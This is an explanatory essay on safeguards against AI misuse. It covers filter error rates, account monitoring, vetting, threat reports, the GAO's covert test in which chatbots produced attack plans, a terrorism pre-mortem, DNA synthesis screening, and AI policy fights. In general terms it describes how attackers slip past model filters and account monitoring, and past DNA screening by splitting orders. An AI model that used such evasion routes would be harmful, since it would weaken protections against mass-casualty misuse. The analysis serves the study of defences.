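Errors on harmless requests matter a lot because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles 100 million exchanges and 100 of them are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

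When a test looks for something very rare, most of its alarms will be false even if it is accurate. This is called the base-rate problem. A more lenient filter would raise fewer false alarms but let more attackers through.

A second check can remove nearly all the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it is just as accurate and looks only at what the first one flagged. It confirms about 90 of the 95 true alarms and repeats only about 100 of the 100,000 false ones. Nearly half the remaining alarms are now real, and the reviewer can get through them in two days. However, the two checks together miss ten malicious exchanges instead of five.

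Dual-use requests make this calculation too optimistic. The first filter is more likely to flag harmless exchanges that resemble an attacker's, such as a virologist asking how a virus gets into human cells or a security engineer testing an attack on her own network. A second filter applied to the same text will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 false alarms come from people like these, and the second filter flags half of them again. About 10,000 false alarms then remain instead of 100, and only about one alarm in 110 is real.

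A developer who wants to miss fewer malicious exchanges can block whatever either of two filters flags. If each filter misses five malicious exchanges in 100 and their errors are independent, only about one in 400 would get past both. But if those five look like ordinary coursework, both filters may miss all of them.

Adding more filters that read the same text has limited value. A useful second check needs different information, such as the account's other activity or who controls it.

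### Accounts and identities

Developers also examine conversations after they end. These checks can use larger, slower models because no user is waiting for an answer, and they can cover many exchanges together. Counting flags by account removes most random errors. In the invented example, an ordinary user with 100 exchanges has about a 0.5% chance of collecting two or more false flags, while someone who sends 30 malicious requests would collect 28 or 29 correct ones.

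Account monitoring could still mistake the virologist for an attacker. If a filter flagged her work as often as it flagged the harmless biology questions in Anthropic's test, she would get about 21 flags in 100 exchanges, much closer to the attacker's rate than to an ordinary user's. A human reviewer who read her conversations might still be unsure about her, as Anthropic was about the scientists in its own records. Account monitoring also fails when an attacker spreads the work over many accounts or uses someone else's account, as the criminals who stole companies' AI keys did.

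For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, its model Astra refuses a wider range of requests and its monitoring systems use more context. This spares most users the strictest treatment, but someone OpenAI wrongly classes as higher-risk gets a less useful product, perhaps without knowing why.

Developers also use identity checks to find people who have a good reason to ask for restricted help. Anthropic exempts some customers from its real-time CBRN filters after employees manually review whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its own systems. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

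Vetting can let the virologist resume her work, which better filters are unlikely to do completely. But it checks organisations more than intentions. A scientist at a respected institute could pass and then misuse the access, or a thief could steal the institute's credentials. Anthropic considers both unlikely because it keeps monitoring trusted customers and searches for leaked keys. A large drug company can produce the paperwork for vetting, but an independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may find it much harder, even though neither is necessarily more dangerous.

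All of these safeguards depend on the attacker using the developer's service. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without filters or monitoring, so ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee needs a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If, hypothetically, a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, copying them out would take more than two days, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary in 2025 and still wanted better protection against insiders.

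### Bans and threat reports

When investigators conclude that somebody is misusing a model, the company usually bans the user. A ban is quick, and unlike a refusal it stops everything the person was doing with the account. But banned users can move to another company, download an open-weight model, or return under another name, as the operator in the mosquito-borne virus case did.

Companies can close part of this gap by telling one another what they have seen. An email address, a payment method or a distinctive piece of malware may mean little to one developer but match a case that another has already investigated. Companies can also agree on how to rate the severity of weaknesses, and OpenAI says it is working with others on a common scale for jailbreaks. Sharing intelligence doesn't stop misuse by people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Companies also have to withhold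 much of their information about users who may be innocent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel welcomes Anthropic's September 2026 report as real evidence in a debate that had relied too much on hypotheticals. Stiefel is most encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity in every case, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

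Threat reports are very good evidence that people attempt such misuse, but poor evidence that the safeguards work, because they include only the cases the company caught. If Anthropic had missed nine operations for each one it found, its report would read much the same. Readers also can't work out how many innocent customers lost their accounts. Publishing detailed reports can help attackers learn what gave them away.

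Outsiders can measure how many harmful requests a model's safeguards miss by posing as attackers, because they know how many they made. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this in a covert test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that its investigators used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced such plans, including plans for bombings in American cities and strikes on the power grid.

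This result is less surprising than it seems, at least for the bombings, because the most heavily tested safeguards cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A plan for an ordinary bombing falls under none of these, so only the general safeguards apply. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, says there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Viable plans also don't by themselves show that a model adds risk beyond existing tools, since a search engine might have been just as useful.

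### How an attack could get through

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, looks for weak points before an attack exposes them. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out what could have caused it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards, and his colleagues examined how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The study includes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

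Separating these three groups is useful because a good decision by one can't always make up for a mistake by another. A developer can release a model with weak safeguards, or fail to notice that it has crossed a threshold. Distributors, such as the sites that host open-weight models, can make an unsafe version easy to find. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* put the number of open-weight models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed at about 7,000. Many of these may be too weak to help with anything serious, so the number matters less than how capable the best of them are. Governments can leave a kind of attack out of their testing, as the Combating Terrorism Center thinks the United States has done with conventional terrorism.

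Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the group counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group took these figures from laws on frontier AI. An incident could meet this definition and still fall far short of a catastrophe in the Delphi survey, which set the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

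The nine predictions are about the first attack, so they can't be tested until one happens. Casper told Pazzanese that he expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already worry about. After an attack, people would probably know within days whether he was right. He also expects the attackers to have used either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. Checking this could take months, because investigators would need the attackers' devices or a company's logs.

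The second forecast is also hard to prove wrong. Almost the only thing that would contradict it is an attack aided by a closed model with good safeguards, and after an attack, people would be tempted to say that any model that had helped must have had poor safeguards. To test the forecast properly, someone would have to set a standard for good safeguards in advance, such as the share of harmful requests a model must block in an independent trial.

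The first forecast is riskier. An ordinary bombing could easily injure more than 50 people, and GAO's investigators have already obtained viable plans for one from four leading chatbots. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich, also one of the study's authors, that the group began using AI years ago. If terrorists planned such a bombing with a chatbot's help, it could pass the casualty threshold without involving biology, chemistry or hacking. Investigators would then have to determine whether the attackers could have done just as well without the chatbot, which is very hard when a group already knows how to make bombs.

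## Open letters, refusals and law

A developer can guard its own model, but it can't make a DNA company check its customers or stop a government from buying AI elsewhere. To change what others do, researchers have signed open letters, refused certain work and pressed for laws. A June 2026 letter about synthetic DNA is the best case for judging whether this works, because its signatories asked for something specific and lawmakers have since acted on part of the request.

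### How synthesis screening works

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Someone could also order a virus in pieces and join them, because viral genomes are short. The genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic code. Microbiologists who built poliovirus from scratch in 2002 spent $300,000. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the price of the same genetic material today at under $1,000, though the buyer would still need the laboratory skill to use it.

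To screen an order, a company first compares the DNA sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Companies that screen thoroughly also keep records of their orders. If somebody buys a dangerous sequence in pieces that each look harmless, investigators can later put the orders together and trace the buyer.

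Free software can check the sequences, so most of the cost comes from checking the customers. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. Campaigners often say that a fifth of orders go unscreened. Jaime Yassif, formerly of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), derives this figure from the consortium's estimated 80% share of the world market, which assumes that members screen every order and that nobody else screens any. The figure is also a poor measure of an attacker's chances, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The strategy paper's writers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their shared office, and nobody asked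 them any questions.

How much partial screening helps depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker tries suppliers at random, that suppliers who screen always catch the order, and that each refusal leads to a report that ends the plot half the time. If 20% of suppliers screen, the attacker gets the DNA about 89% of the time. That falls to 67% at 50% coverage, 33% at 80% and 18% at 90%, so later gains in coverage reduce the risk much more than early ones. But if refusals have no consequences, or the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, even 90% coverage only delays the attacker.

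The strategy paper's more detailed model gives a similar result, with screening achieving little until 50–60% of suppliers do it. The paper's target for 2030 is more than 80% of companies. This counts companies rather than sales, so the consortium's market share doesn't meet it. The paper compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison probably makes screening look more effective than it is. A car thief steals repeatedly, so even a small risk of being caught each time adds up, whereas someone planning an epidemic may have to succeed only once.

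### Ways around the check

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, points out that rules covering only sequences of 50 nucleotides or more leave an obvious gap, because an attacker could buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and assemble them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries that people can alter a pathogen in many ways without ordering a whole genome.

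Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new techniques for assembling genomes from short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless somebody patches them. They also accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, which is more credible because all three work at Sentinel Bio, a funder of screening work.

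Laboratories can also print DNA on benchtop machines without ordering it. A customer check won't stop an insider who has a legitimate reason to order dangerous material. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of the anthrax attacks, would have passed one easily.

### The June 2026 letter

The letter appeared late on 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised it. The signatories asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, and for makers of the machines that print them. They wanted Congress to act "this session", and suggested that states consider their own rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

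The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists all the signatories. Besides Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, they include the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta, the chief executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa, and David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins. Sayash Kapoor, who opposes giving governments broad power over which models companies release, also signed, as did Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models. The Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) records that Ben Brooks, another signatory, wrote of "unusual bedfellows".

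They could agree because DNA screening works the same way whether the customer learned virology from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Someone who expects AI to coach terrorists can support screening as a barrier that will remain when lack of knowledge no longer stops them. Kapoor can support it as the kind of "downstream" defence he has long recommended, one that leaves developers free to publish their models. The text avoids the dispute by calling the evidence on present-day danger "genuinely mixed", a fair description of the laboratory trials.

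DNA manufacturers also have a commercial reason to want a screening law. Screening costs money and sometimes means turning a customer away. Gammack complains that a supplier who skips it may win the order. A law would impose the same costs on his competitors.

The AI companies risked little by signing, because the proposed law would bind DNA suppliers and not them. Their signatures are good evidence that they take biological misuse seriously, but weak evidence that they would accept equally strict rules on their own products. Amodei gave stronger evidence of this than the others by calling for compulsory testing of models the same month.

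### The case against compulsory screening

Opponents argue that deciding which sequences count as dangerous is subjective and that the costs could burden small companies, according to Quartz (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Some policymakers also suspect regulatory capture, since large suppliers are asking for a rule that might keep new ones out.

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) answers these objections on behalf of two organisations that favour a mandate. About four companies dominate the bulk market, but they compete fiercely. Dozens of smaller ones make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a minor expense. Free screening tools exist. Almost all the suppliers and scientists interviewed said that the biggest cost was not knowing how much screening was enough, which a clear standard would fix.

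That is a good answer on software costs but a weaker one on staff costs. Hovde and colleagues themselves note that larger companies can spread fixed costs over more orders, which is what a small competitor would complain about. Cheaper customer checks would help more than the argument about competition does.

The objection about subjectivity is also partly right. Gammack concedes that deciding whether a customer has a legitimate reason can depend on personal judgement, and he wants standards that an auditor could apply. But suppliers who screen voluntarily already make these judgements in their own ways, so opponents would have to show that a common standard would make the judgements worse.

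Supporters also cite a British analysis that found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent on screening. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits, and therefore the ratio, depend on a guess about how often screening would prevent an epidemic, which would be a very rare event. The Institute for Progress knows of no case in which anyone has built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

### What the signatories got

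Congress has not passed the law, and little hope remains of action "this session". Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026, four months before the letter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, 2026). It would require everyone who sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial testing (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). In mid-November, NTI was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

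The White House went further on 5 November, when it issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Suppliers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA synthesisers must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault.

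The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, but the policy can still offer indirect protection if suppliers find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. It also covers only new benchtop machines, and manufacturers don't have to take back the many already in use, as Gronvall notes. Drew Endy of Stanford, who signed the letter and calls the change real progress, doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part in time.

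California's law covers private customers as well. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state, or sell them to customers there, must follow the September 2024 federal screening framework and publicly state that they do. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each day of a violation, up from $1,000 in the June version of the bill (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2021, partly because of how it would have funded a new state programme and partly because he feared a patchwork of rules. AB 1864 avoids the funding problem by relying on federal guidance.

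Five weeks after Newsom signed, the White House replaced that guidance with a stricter standard, so Californian suppliers now have to meet the old one. California's law covers nearly all customers but relies on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The federal policy includes independent verification but covers only people with federal money.

Both also publish information that an attacker could use. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a public federal list of approved suppliers. The Institute for Progress warns against such lists because they show an attacker which suppliers to avoid. In the invented example, that knowledge made screening nearly useless. A national law would largely solve this problem, since every American supplier would have to screen and the list would reveal little.

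The letter seems to deserve little credit for either measure. President Trump had ordered the federal policy in May 2025, more than a year before the letter, and the policy arrived 15 months after the deadline. The California Assembly passed AB 1864 by 78 votes to 0 in May 2026. When the bill reached the state senate in June, no one had written to oppose it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), and Anthropic was among its supporters. The letter may have helped get the House bill introduced, and it made opposition more awkward, but most of what the signatories have gained so far was already under way.

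Unlike most defences against biological misuse, screening can be tested without waiting for an attack. Testers can pose as customers, order disguised sequences and count how many suppliers send them. One such study in 2025 suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, though the Institute for Progress says several unpublished studies support the general finding. The strategy paper's goal is for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If testers placed the same orders before and after October 2027, they could see fairly directly whether the federal policy had worked.

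American rules would still not cover most of the world's suppliers. Of roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, a quarter are in the United States and a third are in China. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy does. In at least one case, a German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI and signed the letter, wants screening to be one of several safeguards, including controls on who can use the most capable biological design tools.

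### Refusing the work

Researchers can also refuse to build something. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. They asked the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but it kept the right to do other military work.

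Google agreed to most of what the employees asked, but they achieved much less of what they wanted beyond the company. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after making it.

In 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US Defense Department the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It already supplied Claude to the department under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said that it had no plans to break the law and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military operates. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the law hadn't caught up with AI. For instance, the government can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's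 life. He objected to autonomous weapons partly because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone, which is a worry about malfunction as much as misuse.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a firm out of defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It said the agreement contained similar limits, and tightened the wording on domestic surveillance after public criticism.

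Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to hold to the same two limits. When Anthropic sued in March, more than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned.

On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither order settled whether the government could punish a supplier for setting such terms.

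Anthropic kept its limits at the risk of losing a large customer, but its refusal didn't keep capable AI from the department. A refusal works best when few others can do the job, and several companies now can. The refusal did make the terms of such contracts a public issue and led to the change in OpenAI's wording. Outsiders can't measure whether that wording affects what the military does, because the systems run on classified networks.

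### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require models to pass any test or define how much risk is too much.

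The law covers deliberate misuse only in part. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a hacker directs each step falls outside that part of the definition.

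The law also includes a version of marginal risk, since it excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which is the subject of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Developers have to report harm that has happened, but not every attempt they stop. Anthropic probably would not have had to report the five biological cases it described in September.

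Separate laws cover fraud and sexual deepfakes. On the day he signed the DNA law, Newsom also signed measures against using AI to impersonate people or to make explicit deepfakes of them without consent. These measures apply mainly to the person who misuses the tool, who may be anonymous or abroad.

The European Union requires developers to do more to prevent harm. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must set an acceptable level of risk in advance, test the model against it, and report serious incidents. They must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

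Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. As in California, each company decides what risk is acceptable, though European regulators can challenge its decision. The European Commission's powers to fine developers of these models were due to begin in August 2026.

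Regulators can count how many companies publish frameworks, use outside evaluators and file reports on time, but they have a much harder time telling whether the rules reduce misuse. A rise in reported incidents might mean that attackers were more active or that companies were looking harder. Most of the largest developers had also adopted some form of safety framework before either law required one.

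### The Paris Call

International agreements on misuse remain looser than either law. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to let outsiders test their systems "where appropriate" and to warn one another of serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines or shared limits on risk.

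The promise to share warnings is the more useful of the two, since banned users can move to another company. Outsiders could check that promise if the signatories disclosed how many alerts they sent and how quickly. The promise on testing is nearly impossible to break, because each signatory can decide that a test isn't appropriate. Google and Meta didn't sign the agreement, and neither did the United States or China, where most frontier models come from.
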